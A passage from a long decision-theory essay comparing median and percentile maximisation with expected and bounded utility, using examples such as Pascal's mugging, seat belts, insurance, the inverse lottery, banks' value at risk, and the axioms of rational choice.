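The formula works well for probabilities up to about 10%. Near 50% the shift grows quickly, then jumps by nearly a million units. An agent would give up at most 3,540 units to avoid a 49.99% chance of the disaster, but nearly a million to avoid a 50.01% chance. Mennen called this a "weird discontinuity around 50%" and said that the rule still undervalues protection against losses that are large compared with the background uncertainty. At other percentiles, the jump comes when a disaster's probability reaches τ, or a jackpot's reaches 1 − τ.

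### Comparison with bounded utility

Carl Shulman asked yttrium why one would not just use a bounded utility function. He thought the median rule looked like a "lossy compression" of the choices such a function would produce, and added that a bounded function lets the agent prefer larger payoffs when they are probable.

For small chances, Shulman is nearly right. If the background is fixed, [τ − F(m − V)]/f(m) depends only on V, so we can treat it as the prize's utility, u(V). The shift from several small chances is then about p₁u(V₁) + p₂u(V₂) + …, which is an expected utility, with u bounded above and below. With σ = 1,000, the median maximiser acts as if a gain of 100 were worth 99.8, a gain of 1,000 were worth 856, and no gain were worth more than 1,253. When it chooses only among small chances, its choices look the same as those of an expected-utility maximiser with utility function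 u.

Economists call a function that plays this role a local utility, after work by Mark Machina. *Affine Gateaux Differentials and the von Mises Statistical Calculus* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2024) shows that, under certain conditions, the local utility is the influence function. The result requires the function to be continuous, and the percentile's influence function jumps at m, so it doesn't strictly apply here. For a small change, the compression keeps only whether a life ends above or below m, so a disaster that takes a life just below m counts as much as one that takes it a billion units below.

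yttrium answered Shulman by saying that very bad outcomes should be possible, and that a lottery with a one in a million chance of 10 million units should be worth playing often enough. Neither seems a good reason to reject a bound. The floor can be very low, and an expected-utility maximiser whose utility rises in step with winnings up to 10 million would buy even a single 1-unit ticket. The median maximiser is the one that refuses single tickets unless its background is wide enough. With a normal background, σ would have to be at least about 800,000.

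Mennen went further and argued that people who refuse the mugger had bounded preferences all along. In his proposed test, an agent chooses between two options. One gives a slightly better outcome but carries a tiny probability p of a disaster, and the other gives a slightly worse outcome but carries the same probability p of a prize. If for some p the agent would choose the first option no matter how terrible the disaster and how wonderful the prize, the agent's utility is bounded.

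A median maximiser with σ = 1,000 passes this test for boundedness. Replacing a chance p of the worst disaster with a chance p of the best prize raises its median by at most about 2,507p, so it won't give up 5 units for that swap when p is below 0.2%. But passing the test implies bounded utility only for an agent that maximises expected utility. As a commenter on *Against Expected Utility* noted, either a bounded or an unbounded utility function can describe a median maximiser's preferences, because the median depends only on how outcomes rank. Refusing the mugger is therefore compatible with both bounded and unbounded utility.

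Median maximisers and expected-utility maximisers with bounded utility respond differently to changes in background uncertainty. Bardsley (1993), in *Local utility functions*, notes that a local utility function does not stay the same under large changes in risk. If σ rises from 1,000 to a million, the most that a median maximiser will give up for a given small chance rises a thousandfold. At the higher σ, it will give 5 units to a mugger who has a four in a million chance of keeping his promise. Background uncertainty can also affect an expected-utility maximiser with bounded utility, for example by bringing it closer to its utility ceiling. But whatever the background, a chance p can never change its expected utility by more than p times the distance between the floor and the ceiling.

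The cap also depends on the density at the percentile, which can be very low even when σ is moderate. Suppose an agent's life depends mainly on one event, after which its total utility will be close to either 0 or 10,000 with equal probability. Let the totals around each value be normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100. The median is 5,000, but the total is very unlikely to fall near it. Adding a 1% chance of gaining 20,000 makes the total more likely than not to fall in the upper group or above it, which raises the median to about 9,770. A median maximiser would therefore give up over 4,700 units for a gamble with an expected value of 200, so a cap that doesn't depend on the size of the prize can still be far too high.

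In *Against Expected Utility*, Houshalter argued against bounded utility with an example in which the gain is likely. Suppose the utility of saving lives levels off near 1,000, so that saving 2,000 people is only 0.001% better than saving 1,000. An agent with this utility function would refuse a gamble with a 99% chance of saving 2,000 people and a 1% chance of losing 1,000, whereas a median maximiser would accept it. Houshalter called the refusal the exact opposite of Pascal's mugging. The bound was meant to make the agent ignore improbable rewards, but it makes the agent ignore large ones, however probable they are.

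A commenter replied that Houshalter had set the bound too low, which seems right about this example. A utility function can start out equal to the number of lives saved, n, and gradually approach a ceiling of a million, as 1,000,000 × (1 − e^(−n/1,000,000)) does. An agent that maximises the expected value of this function takes the 99% chance of saving 2,000. It also won't give up one certain life for a chance below one in a million of saving any number of people. But Houshalter's objection still applies when the numbers are larger. This agent prefers saving 4.6 million people for certain to a 99% chance of saving twice as many, and an agent with any bounded utility function that always increases with the number of people saved must eventually refuse such trades.

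The commenter thought this was the right behaviour when the numbers are large enough. The example was a choice between a guaranteed civilisation of 3↑↑↑3 happy lives and a gamble with a 99% chance of 3↑↑↑↑3 happy lives and a 1% chance of extinction. Houshalter was inclined to take the gamble, and a median maximiser would too.

The median rule runs into trouble if the offer recurs. Suppose each new offer would again multiply the population enormously at an independent 1% risk of extinction, and nothing else is uncertain. A median maximiser that plans for the whole series accepts 68 offers, which gives it a 49.5% chance of extinction, and refuses the 69th because extinction would then be more likely than not. An expected-utility maximiser with bounded utility stops once the population is so large that further growth is no longer worth a 1% risk of extinction. That seems a better reason to stop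 than the total risk being about to pass 50%.

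## Harms and benefits that a percentile cannot see

A percentile depends on how many possible lives lie above and below it, not how far away they are, so the worst lives can become a billion units worse, or the best a billion units better, without changing it. In a comment on *Median Expectation & Robust Utility*, the blogger noted that any outcome with a probability above 50% determines a gamble's median, whatever the other outcomes are.

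Background uncertainty reduces this problem for a gamble that is independent of the rest of the agent's life, because the gamble moves at least a few possible lives across the percentile. But some choices matter only in lives that are already going very badly or very well. Insurance pays out only after a disaster, and first aid helps only someone who is hurt. If a choice moves no life across the percentile, it doesn't affect the score.

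### Seat belts, a button and house insurance

A median maximiser that considers the seat-belt decision in isolation never wears a belt if its lifetime risk of a fatal crash is below 50%. Armstrong himself called this ridiculous in *Median utility rather than mean?* If the agent makes only one trip and nothing else is uncertain, it leaves the belt off even when the chance of death is one in three.

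Mennen thought Armstrong should take this failure much more seriously. To a median maximiser, the decision to wear a seat belt, considered on its own, looks just like Pascal's mugging. In both cases it could accept a small loss for a small chance of making an enormous difference, and it declines. Most people think the belt is worth wearing but the mugger is not worth paying, so the cases must differ in some important way that the median maximiser ignores. Mennen therefore gave the rule no credit for refusing the mugger, and remarked that choosing at random would mean refusing about half the time. Another commenter, Irgy, suggested that a median maximiser might not pay a dollar to stop a mugger from shooting its mother if it couldn't see the gun.

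Houshalter was not confident that someone who would ride in a car only once would be making a mistake by not wearing a seat belt, because that person would have a 99.99% chance of coming out ahead. Mennen replied with the example of an agent whose only decision ever is whether to press a button that kills them with 49% probability and otherwise pays $5. Pressing it gives the agent a 51% chance of coming out ahead. Houshalter's defence must therefore fail at some probability between 99.99% and 51%, and the median rule gives no basis for choosing that probability.

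If the lives in which the agent survives vary in value by a few dollars, a median maximiser will not press the button. Mennen's example of house insurance is harder to answer in this way. A fire puts the owner in the bottom half of possible lives even with the insurance money. The payout improves a life that stays below the median, so Mennen concluded that insurance is worth nothing to a median maximiser. Armstrong said that he would consider all the financial decisions in the owner's life together. Mennen replied that the problem arises for any decision that affects only very good or very bad outcomes.

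An invented example helps show how far Mennen is right. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a fire destroys a house worth $300,000, so the expected loss is $3,000. When the rest of the owner's wealth is uncertain, assume it is normally distributed with a standard deviation of $100,000.

| Situation | Most that a median maximiser would pay for full cover |
|---|---|
| Nothing else is uncertain | $0 |
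| Other wealth is uncertain | about $1,260 |
| Other wealth is uncertain, and the fire also does harm worth $200,000 that no payout can repair | about $60 |

The insurance is almost worthless in the last row, which is closest to Mennen's example. The middle row is also a problem for the rule, because when the risk is small and other wealth is roughly normal, removing the risk raises the median by less than the expected loss, however widely that wealth is spread. Insurers have to charge more than the expected loss to cover their costs, so this owner never buys house insurance at a market price. An expected-utility maximiser often does, because losing $300,000 can hurt it far more than 100 times as much as losing $3,000. That reason doesn't apply to a median maximiser, which considers only how outcomes rank.

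The same thing happens at the top of the distribution. Suppose an inventor has a 20% chance of a breakthrough, which would make her life better than any life she could have without one. A patent could multiply her gains a thousandfold, but only in lives already in the top fifth. If she maximises the median, she won't pay even a small fee for it in advance.

Mennen also pointed out that the agent has no incentive to limit damage once an injury has put it in the bottom half of outcomes. Even a policy of suicide after every such injury would leave the median unchanged. A tie-breaker could make the agent prefer treatment when treatment requires no sacrifice. It wouldn't help if the agent had to give up one unit of utility in every life, say by learning first aid, to be able to treat itself. An agent that recalculated its median after the injury would look after itself again, because all its remaining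 possible lives would be injured ones. But an agent that recalculates whenever its situation changes loses the benefits of planning for a whole life, which Armstrong's defence of the median relies on.

### Whether many risks make the agent careful

Armstrong's reply to the seat-belt problem was that the other dangers in a life add up, so a median maximiser takes precautions against most of them. This works only if there are enough dangers. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a very rough guess of 8 in a million for the risk of crossing a road without looking. At one crossing a day, that adds up to about 21% over 80 years. The post argues that we can divide a worthwhile set of precautions so finely that each one looks negligible. The percentile rule avoids that mistake by adding the crossings together, but 21% is still too little to affect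 the median, so a median maximiser looks both ways only if other dangers bring the total above 50%.

Armstrong then added injuries to the model. He assumed that any injury is worse than any amount of inconvenience, so the agent wants the median life to be free of even light injuries. It will accept any chance of injury below 50%. Armstrong argued that this makes the probability of death very low, because light injuries are much more common than deaths. If two light injuries are worse than one, the agent becomes more careful still. He expected it to behave more like an expected-value maximiser once it could trade injuries against inconvenience.

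In the comments on *Median utility rather than mean?*, Mennen objected that nothing in the argument makes the agent prefer an injury to death. Suppose one policy carries a 49% chance of death and no chance of injury, and another carries a 49% chance of a light injury and no chance of death. If the two policies have the same outcomes the other 51% of the time, their medians are equal. Armstrong answered that it is easy to construct single choices in which using the median gives bad results, but said he was talking about many decisions taken together. Mennen replied that even then, the result depends on how much inconvenience it takes to remove each percentage point of each risk.

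Armstrong is right if the same precautions prevent both injuries and deaths. Suppose that 99 accidents in 100 cause a light injury and one causes a death, and that every precaution reduces both by the same proportion. To keep the chance of any accident below 50%, the agent must keep the expected number of accidents below 0.69. This also keeps its chance of dying in an accident below about 0.7%.

Mennen can be right if some precautions prevent only injuries and others only deaths. Suppose a careless life would bring an average of 5 light injuries and 0.6 fatal accidents. The agent can choose among 500 precautions that each prevent 0.01 injuries on average and 600 that each prevent 0.001 fatal accidents, all equally inconvenient. To reduce the total from 5.6 to 0.69 with the least inconvenience, the agent takes 491 precautions against injury and none against death. It will probably never have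 a light injury, but it has a 45% chance of a fatal accident.

Seat belts prevent injuries as well as deaths, while cancer screening mainly prevents deaths. By Armstrong's argument, a median maximiser therefore has a much better reason to wear a seat belt than to get screened.

Armstrong's suggestion that injuries add up helps a little more. If light injuries are so common that every life contains many of them, a change in the risk of death moves the median. Suppose the number of injuries is roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, and death is worse than any number of them. A 10% chance of death then lowers the median by about as much as 1.4 extra light injuries. The agent now prefers injury to death, but it won't accept two extra light injuries to avoid a 10% chance of dying.

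Armstrong acknowledged that some rare events might be so bad or so good that they should count for more than their place in the ranking. He suggested adding hypothetical choices to the agent's real ones, which would bring the agent closer to maximising the average. A homeowner could plan as if it had a million houses to insure. But an agent could equally plan to pay a mugger by imagining that it would meet quintillions of independent muggers. To include the imaginary houses and leave out the imaginary muggers, the agent must already know which rare events deserve weight, and the percentile was supposed to determine that. Mennen made the related point that a version of the rule too similar to averaging might lead the agent to pay the mugger.

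### The inverse lottery

Someone who knows that an agent ignores rare losses can make money from that agent. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* considered disregarding any event that the agent expects to encounter less than once in its life. A commenter replied that if people did this, an "Inverse Lottery" would be very profitable to run. In this lottery, 10,000 people take tickets. One of them, chosen at random, must pay $20,000, and the others each receive $1.

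The organiser pays out $9,999 and collects $20,000, for a profit of $10,001. Each ticket loses its holder about $1 on average. But each holder has only a 0.01% chance of having to pay, so an agent that faces no other uncertainty and maximises the median, the 5th percentile or the 1st percentile will take a ticket.

The organiser can also run the lottery repeatedly. If a median maximiser can enter as many separate lotteries as it likes, it enters 6,931. Its median result is a gain of $6,931, but its expected result is a loss of $6,932. If 10,000 median maximisers all do this, the organiser makes about $69 million. A 5th-percentile maximiser stops after 512 lotteries, and a 1st-percentile maximiser stops after 100.

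A median maximiser will refuse this lottery if it is uncertain enough about its other wealth. If that wealth is normally distributed with a standard deviation above about $8,100, the risk of paying $20,000 lowers its median by more than the $1 it receives. The organiser can instead sell 100,000 tickets and make the loser pay $200,000. The average loss per ticket is still about $1, but even with a standard deviation of $15,000, the risk now lowers the median by only 19 cents, so the median maximiser accepts.

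Houshalter conceded that a median maximiser is exploitable but thought an expected-value maximiser was more so, since a mugger can leave it worse off almost every time. That is fair if we count how often each agent loses. But the mugger has to claim magic powers, whereas the inverse lottery needs only a random draw and a way to collect the money. The 10,000 players are also certain to lose $10,001 between them, so they would all stay out if they maximised any percentile of their combined winnings.

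The players are unlikely to learn of the danger from experience in time. *Reverse lotteries with friends* uses nearly the same name for small regular gains with a rare disaster, and gives going without a seat belt as an example. Its author had grown excited about a principle after it worked well a handful of times, then realised it might go badly wrong one time in a thousand. Someone who takes a one in a thousand risk 50 times has a 95% chance of seeing only the benefits.

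### Value at risk

Banks have long experience with a percentile in the form of value at risk, which they state as a loss. If a portfolio's 5% value at risk over a day is $1 million, there is a 5% chance of losing more than that in the day. (With a limited number of possible losses, it is the smallest amount that the loss has at most a 5% chance of exceeding.)

Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori (2001) illustrate the main weakness of value at risk with two portfolios. In the worst 5% of cases, the first always loses 100 euros, while the second loses anything from 100 euros to an arbitrarily large sum. Both have the same value at risk. A bank can therefore play the inverse lottery with its own money by selling cover against a disaster that has a 0.5% chance of happening. It collects the premium, and its 1% value at risk does not reflect the possible payout.

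Value at risk can also make spreading risk look dangerous. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have. Value at risk lacks one of them, subadditivity, which requires that the combined risk of two holdings never exceed the sum of their separate risks.

*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives the standard counterexample, which uses two independent bonds that each have a 3% chance of default. If each bond costs $100 and is worth nothing after a default, then, ignoring interest, the 5% value at risk of either bond is zero, because the chance of a loss is only 3%. An investor who holds both has a 5% value at risk of $100, because the chance that at least one defaults is 1 − 0.97², or 5.91%.

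The alternative that banks eventually adopted is expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst cases. For an investor with $200 to divide, the two measures at the 5% level give opposite advice:

| Portfolio | Possible losses | Value at risk | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 in one bond | $200 (3%) | $0 | $120 |
| $100 in each bond | $100 (5.82%), $200 (0.09%) | $100 | $101.80 |

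In the first row, the worst 5% of cases consist of a 3% chance of losing $200 and a 2% chance of losing nothing, so the average loss is $120. Splitting the money between the two bonds reduces this average, because they will almost never default together. An investor who maximises the 5th percentile still puts everything into one bond.

This failure depends on how the losses are distributed. If returns are jointly normal, value at risk at any level below 50% is a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, minus the average return, so a portfolio's value at risk never exceeds the sum of its assets' separate values at risk. The failure occurs when losses are rare and large, like those on the bonds, or when the tails are very heavy. So a percentile is least reliable as a guide to spreading risk in the sort of case for which Armstrong and yttrium recommended it.

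The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, proposed moving from value at risk to expected shortfall in its *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012). The review covered the capital that banks must hold against losses on the assets they trade. According to the Financial Stability Institute's *Revised market risk framework* (2017), weaknesses in the earlier rules had left banks with far too little of this capital before the global financial crisis. The committee's final standard, published in January 2016, replaced value at risk at the 99% level (the loss with a 1% chance of being exceeded) with expected shortfall at the 97.5% level (the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases).

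*Quantitative Methods in Finance* presents the failure of subadditivity as the argument behind the change, but the Basel Committee said in its second consultation, in 2013, that the purpose was to capture "tail risk" better, which is the problem Acerbi's two portfolios illustrate. The new levels fit that explanation. If losses are normal with average zero, the old measure is 2.33 standard deviations and the new one is 2.34, so a bank with normal losses would need almost the same capital as before. A bank whose worst losses are much larger than a normal distribution implies would need more.

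Value at risk stayed in use long after its critics had identified these problems. According to Daníelsson and his co-authors, banks and regulators preferred it mainly because it needs less data and is easier to check against results. To check a 1% value at risk, a regulator counts the days on which the loss exceeded it, which should be two or three in a year of 250 trading days. Expected shortfall is harder to check because it also depends on how large those few losses were. *Mooted VAR substitute cannot be back-tested, says top quant* reports that the mathematician Paul Embrechts urged the committee to keep value at risk because its replacement could not be properly tested against results.

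An agent that is choosing a policy for its whole life can't use most of this defence, since it will observe only one result and can't count how often lives fall below a percentile. Like a bank, though, it doesn't have to estimate how bad the worst outcomes are. But a bank uses value at risk to limit its losses and looks at profits separately, whereas under the percentile rule the same number has to measure both the dangers of a policy and its benefits.

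### Whether a lower percentile helps

An agent who uses a lower percentile responds to rarer harms. Someone who maximises the 1st percentile refuses Mennen's button and prefers to divide the $200 between the two bonds. But if each bond's chance of default falls from 3% to 0.6%, this investor also puts everything into one bond. Either bond alone then has a 1% value at risk of zero, while the chance that at least one of the two defaults is about 1.2%, which is above the 1% cutoff.

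The commenter who described the inverse lottery raised the same difficulty about cutoffs. If people live for 80 years and ignore anything they expect to happen less than once in a lifetime, they should ignore a disaster that happens every 80.01 years but devote their lives to preventing one that happens every 79.99 years. Someone replied that they had considered reducing the weight gradually, from full weight at one expected occurrence per lifetime to none at 0.01, but realized that for a bad enough disaster this only moves the jump from once in 80 years to once in 8,000. They feared that only something like bounded utility would remove the jump.

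A percentile maximiser has a similar jump at τ, so a lower percentile only moves the jump to rarer disasters. Another commenter pointed out that uncertainty about one's lifespan makes the change more gradual. Other background uncertainty has a similar effect, but the agent may still value protection incorrectly, as in the house insurance example.

A lower percentile also makes the agent overlook more benefits. Suppose one policy gives 1 unit for certain, and another gives a million units with probability 98.9% and 0.9 units otherwise. An agent that maximises the 1st percentile chooses the first policy, while a median maximiser chooses the second, as almost anyone would.

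A lower percentile doesn't always make the agent safer either. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of dying young from an illness that it can do nothing about, and all early deaths are equally bad for it. Wearing a seat belt would reduce its total risk of early death from 2.5% to 2%. This doesn't change its 1st percentile, which is an early death with or without the belt. It doesn't change the 5th percentile or the median, which are not early deaths even without it. If nothing else is uncertain, only an agent whose percentile is above 2% and no higher than 2.5% has any reason to wear the belt.

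## Which axioms of rational choice the rule keeps and breaks

The percentile rule satisfies completeness and transitivity, two of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but breaks the other two, independence and continuity. It gives every gamble a number, so an agent following it can always compare two gambles, and its preferences never run in a circle. The agent therefore chooses consistently even though it ignores the size of some harms. Transitivity matters because, as Li explains, someone could lead an agent with circular preferences through a series of trades that each look like an improvement but together leave it worse off.

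### Independence and continuity

Let A be a 60% chance of 10 units and otherwise nothing, and let B be a sure 5 units. Now suppose the agent has only a 60% chance of receiving whichever option they choose, and otherwise gets nothing.

| Gamble | Possible results | Median | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 (60%), 0 (40%) | 10 | 6 |
| B | 5 (100%) | 5 | 5 |
| A mixed with 0 | 10 (36%), 0 (64%) | 0 | 3.6 |
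| B mixed with 0 | 5 (60%), 0 (40%) | 5 | 3 |

A median maximiser prefers A to B, but prefers the mixture with B to the mixture with A. This reversal violates independence. An expected-value maximiser prefers A to B and also prefers the mixture with A to the mixture with B, because mixing multiplies both expected values by 0.6.

The preference reverses because the added zeros fill the bottom 40% of the distribution. The median of the mixture is therefore at about the 17th percentile of the original gamble, since (50 − 40)/60 = 1/6. At that percentile, A gives 0 and B gives 5, so the agent prefers B. If the agent later learns that it has avoided the 40% chance of nothing, it will want to switch back to A, unless it has bound itself to its policy.

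Under the percentile rule, replacing an inner gamble with its own percentile can also change the value of the whole gamble. *A Smoothed GMM for Dynamic Quantile Preferences Estimation* (2026) notes that percentiles do not obey the law of iterated expectation, which lets us replace an inner gamble with its expected value without changing the expected value of the whole. Replacing A with its median of 10 inside the mixture raises the median of the whole from 0 to 10.

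The rule keeps part of the independence axiom. A mixture of two gambles never has a higher percentile than the better gamble or a lower one than the worse. Each gamble has less than a τ chance of ending at or below any level under the lower of the two percentiles, and at least a τ chance of ending at or below the higher one, so the same is true of the mixture. The agent therefore never gains by choosing between two policies at random.

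Li describes independence as often the most controversial of the axioms, and mentions Maurice Allais's paradox, in which people's choices violate it. In one common version, many people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. This pattern doesn't support the percentile rule, because no percentile produces it. Only agents with τ at or below 0.2 take the sure $3,000, and they are indifferent between the other two gambles because both yield $0 at those percentiles.

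Continuity fails because the median jumps. A gamble that gives 10 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a median of 0 if p is 50% or less, and a median of 10 if p is any higher. No value of p gives a median of 5, so no mixture of 10 and 0 is exactly as good as a sure 5. The same is true at every other percentile, with the jump at a different value of p.

The forum post *On The Independence Axiom* compares independence to Euclid's fifth postulate. It argues that an agent who gives up independence but keeps the other three axioms can still order gambles and choose consistently, without having to maximise an expected value. This argument doesn't cover the percentile rule, which also gives up continuity. It isn't needed, though, because ranking gambles by their percentile already orders them.

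Background uncertainty removes both failures when the stakes are small. If utility from the rest of the agent's life is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 or more, a median maximiser prefers A to B both before and after the mixing. A 50% chance of 10 also raises the agent's median utility by 5, so it is as good as a sure 5. But if all the prizes are a thousand times larger, mixing reverses the preference again unless the standard deviation is also about a thousand times larger.

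### Stochastic dominance

The percentile rule never ranks a dominated gamble above the one that dominates it. Suppose gamble A is no more likely than gamble B to end at or below any given level of utility. Then A's chance of ending at or below a level reaches τ at the same level as B's or a higher one, so A's τ-percentile is at least as high. In the September 2026 revision of their paper, Manski and Mullahy call this kind of respect for dominance a basic feature of any reasonable decision rule. Expected value also respects dominance. Respecting dominance does not by itself make an agent fanatical, although philosophers have combined it with further principles to argue for fanaticism.

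In *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance*, Manski and Tetenov (2023) argue that evaluations of statistical methods clearly should respect stochastic dominance, but they see no compelling reason to look only at average losses. They cite Levy and Kroll's 1978 theorem that one distribution dominates another if and only if all its percentiles are at least as high and at least one is higher.

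The theorem also shows why the percentile rule can fail to prefer the better of two gambles. The better gamble may be higher only at percentiles the agent doesn't look at. For example, A gives 0 with probability 40% and 10 with probability 60%, while D gives 9 instead of 0 and is otherwise the same. D is plainly better, but both have a median of 10, so a median maximiser is indifferent between them. Manski thought the rule treats too many gambles as equally good.

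He fixes this by comparing further percentiles in a set order. The agent might start with the median, use the 5th percentile if the medians are equal, then the 95th, and so on. It now chooses D over A, because D's 5th percentile is 9 and A's is 0.

A short list of percentiles isn't enough, since two gambles that differ only in the worst 1% of cases tie at all three of these. Manski's condition is that any two different distributions must differ at some percentile on the list. A list of every fraction between 0 and 1 meets this condition. If two distributions have different τ-percentiles, they also differ over some small range of percentiles just below τ, and every such range contains a fraction. With such a list, the agent always strictly prefers a gamble to any other that it dominates.

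Manski's repair solves the dominance problem, but like any tie-breaker, it makes the agent guard against disasters only when doing so doesn't lower the median. If nothing else is uncertain, a median maximiser with this repair accepts free fire insurance but refuses it at a price of one cent.

### Rules that use only the order of outcomes

If u is a strictly increasing function, any percentile of u(X) equals u applied to the same percentile of X. For example, the median of log wealth is the log of median wealth. Nguyen uses this to show that the choice of u doesn't affect how the rule ranks X and Y. The percentile of u(X) is at least that of u(Y) exactly when u(percentile of X) ≥ u(percentile of Y), which holds exactly when the percentile of X is at least that of Y.

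Relabelling the outcomes 0, 5 and 10 as 0, 9 and 10, for example, leaves A's median higher than B's but changes the expected values to 6 for A and 9 for B, so an expected-value maximiser switches to B. Economists call a rule "ordinal" if it uses only the order of outcomes and "cardinal" if it also uses the distances between them.

An ordinal rule can handle outcomes that have no natural numbers attached. Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, gives careers and letter grades as examples. To average grades, we must first decide how much better an A is than a B, and the choice between two courses may depend on that decision. The median grade stays the same whatever numbers we assign, as long as better grades get higher numbers.

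Manski's paper also studies a rule that maximises the probability of doing better than a fixed target outcome. He traces it to work by Cramér in 1930. Like the percentile rule, it needs only a ranking of outcomes. But as Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1951, it is also a case of expected utility, with a utility of 1 for outcomes above the target and 0 for the rest. It therefore satisfies all four axioms, so using only the order of outcomes doesn't by itself require giving up independence. However, the agent must choose a target and then care only about whether the outcome exceeds it. With a target of 5, the agent prefers a sure 5.01 to a 99% chance of a million.

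To single out percentiles, we need a stronger requirement. If a relabelling moves every outcome x to u(x), it must also move the gamble's score from s to u(s). The target rule fails this requirement because its score is a probability. Chambers (2009), in *An axiomatization of quantiles on the domain of distribution functions*, proved that percentiles are essentially the only scores that meet the requirement, respect dominance and satisfy a technical continuity condition. This condition is weaker than the continuity axiom, which percentiles break.

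Fadina, Liu and Wang (2022), in *One axiom to rule them all*, reach nearly the same conclusion from the relabelling requirement alone, for scores that depend only on a gamble's distribution. Their proof begins with two steps that are easy to follow:

- The score must be one of the gamble's own outcomes. Suppose that a fair coin flip between 0 and 10 had a score of 5. We could relabel outcomes so that 5 becomes 6 while 0 and 10 stay where they are. The gamble would be unchanged, but its score would have to move from 5 to 6, which is impossible. This rules out the average.
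- Take a gamble that is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and suppose that its score is 0.3. We can turn it into any other gamble whose outcomes form an unbroken range by stretching some parts of the scale and squeezing others. The score moves with the outcomes and ends up at the new gamble's 30th percentile.

The rest of the proof extends this to gambles with gaps between their outcomes. For these gambles, the score can be either end of a gap, so the median of the coin flip could be 0 or 10, but the rule must always use the same end.

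Fadina and colleagues strengthen the relabelling requirement, which lets them drop Chambers's other two conditions. Their version also covers relabellings that give several outcomes the same label, such as treating everything above 100 as 100. Respect for dominance then follows without a separate assumption.

If the outcomes have no gaps, the median is the only percentile that always picks out the same outcome after a relabelling reverses their order. For example, the median loss is the median gain with its sign changed, whereas the 5th percentile of gains corresponds to the 95th percentile of losses. Someone who wants to treat good and bad luck alike might take this as a reason to use the median, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks that avoiding very bad lives matters more than achieving very good ones.

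The first step of the proof also shows a limit of Manski's repair. A coin flip between 0 and 10 dominates a sure 0, and a sure 10 dominates the coin flip. If an agent always strictly prefers the dominating option, any sure outcome exactly as good as the flip must lie strictly between 0 and 10. But the relabelling argument rules out every outcome in that range. An agent that uses only the order of outcomes must therefore give up either strict respect for dominance or the assumption that every gamble is exactly as good as some sure outcome.

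The basic percentile rule violates the first, and Manski's repaired rule violates the second. Suppose an agent following the repaired rule compares medians first and breaks ties by the 95th percentile. It prefers the coin flip between 10 and 0 to a sure 0, because both have a median of 0 and the flip has a higher 95th percentile. But it prefers a sure 0.001 to the flip, because 0.001 is above the flip's median.

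### Rostek's pivotal event

Rostek starts only with an agent's choices, whereas Chambers, like Fadina and colleagues, starts with known probabilities. Leonard Savage took the same approach as Rostek in 1954, when he derived expected utility and the agent's beliefs together. Rostek's central axiom is that every option has a pivotal event, and that the agent judges the option by what happens in that event. In all other events, it matters only whether the result is better or worse than the pivotal one.

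Suppose an agent believes an investment has a 20% chance of a storm, in which case it pays 0, a 40% chance of rain, in which case it pays 5, and a 40% chance of sun, in which case it pays 20. For a median maximiser, rain is the pivotal event. Raising the payoff for rain from 5 to 6 makes the investment better, but raising the payoff for sun to 2 million doesn't, and replacing the 0 for a storm with a ruinous loss doesn't make it worse. Rostek describes this behaviour as "pick a typical outcome and discard the tails".

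Rostek uses four other axioms. The agent's preferences must be complete and transitive. It must prefer at least one option to another. Its ranking of which of two events is more likely must not reverse when the payoffs on other events change. The last axiom, a continuity condition, requires that we can divide the world into events so small that adding one doesn't reverse certain preferences. Rostek proves that an agent satisfies all five axioms if and only if it maximises some percentile. Its choices then determine a unique τ and, unless τ is 0 or 1, unique probabilities, but they determine only the order of its utilities.

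An agent's probabilities are hard to recover from its choices if it maximises the median. Savage's method infers them from which of two events the agent would rather bet on. But a median maximiser is indifferent between betting on an event with a 30% chance and one with a 20% chance, because the median outcome of each bet is a loss. Rostek's solution is to add the same third event to both bets. If that event has a 25% chance and doesn't overlap with the others, the bets win with probabilities of 55% and 45%, and the agent prefers the first.

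These theorems show what a percentile maximiser is committed to, but they give little independent support for the rule. Anyone who thinks a median maximiser is wrong to leave off a seat belt will reject the pivotal-event axiom, which directly requires the agent to ignore how bad the worse outcomes are. The relabelling requirement is more attractive at first sight, but it too assumes that distances between outcomes should never matter.

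Dropping that assumption leads to a wider family of rules, in which the percentile can vary with the outcome. Chambers, Miller and colleagues (2025) characterise these rules in *Max- and min-stability under first-order stochastic dominance*. For instance, an agent could score gambles by their median up to 100, but give a higher score only if it is more than 95% sure of getting at least that much. It would prefer a 60% chance of 90 to a sure 80, but would prefer a sure 150 to a 60% chance of 200. The percentile can stay the same or fall as outcomes improve, but it can't rise, so these rules can't describe someone who is most cautious about the worst outcomes.

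### From possible lives to people

Manski and Mullahy judge health policies by the utility of the person at a chosen percentile. They identify this approach with "positional dictatorship", which the social choice theorist Kevin Roberts defined in 1980. A planner who uses a lower percentile is more averse to inequality. In the limiting case, the planner judges a society by its worst-off member, as John Rawls proposed.

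A planner who uses a percentile needs to know only who is better off than whom, whereas a utilitarian planner needs to know how much each person gains or loses, on a scale that is comparable between people. The percentile rule has the same drawback for a planner as for an individual. A planner who maximises median welfare sees no benefit in a policy that helps only the poorest tenth, and no harm in one that takes everything from them. Manski's repair would make this planner favour the first policy if it harmed nobody, but not if it made the person at the median even slightly worse off.

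In welfare economics, the Pareto principle is the counterpart of dominance in individual choice. It requires that a policy at least as good for everyone be at least as good for society. Manski and Mullahy note that dominance captures the essence of this principle when the planner considers only the distribution of welfare, not who receives it.

Nguyen shows that a different difficulty arises when a group chooses between gambles and its members use different percentiles. Suppose the three members of a pension board use the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, and the board compromises on the 30th. Two portfolios can be equal at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles but differ at the 30th, so the board prefers one of them although every member is indifferent.

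To avoid this, the board must adopt one member's percentile. Even then, unless all the members use the same percentile, the board may be indifferent between two portfolios when one member prefers the first and nobody prefers the second. The board could avoid both problems by using a weighted average of the members' percentiles that gives every member some weight. But an average depends on the distances between outcomes, so the rule would no longer be ordinal.

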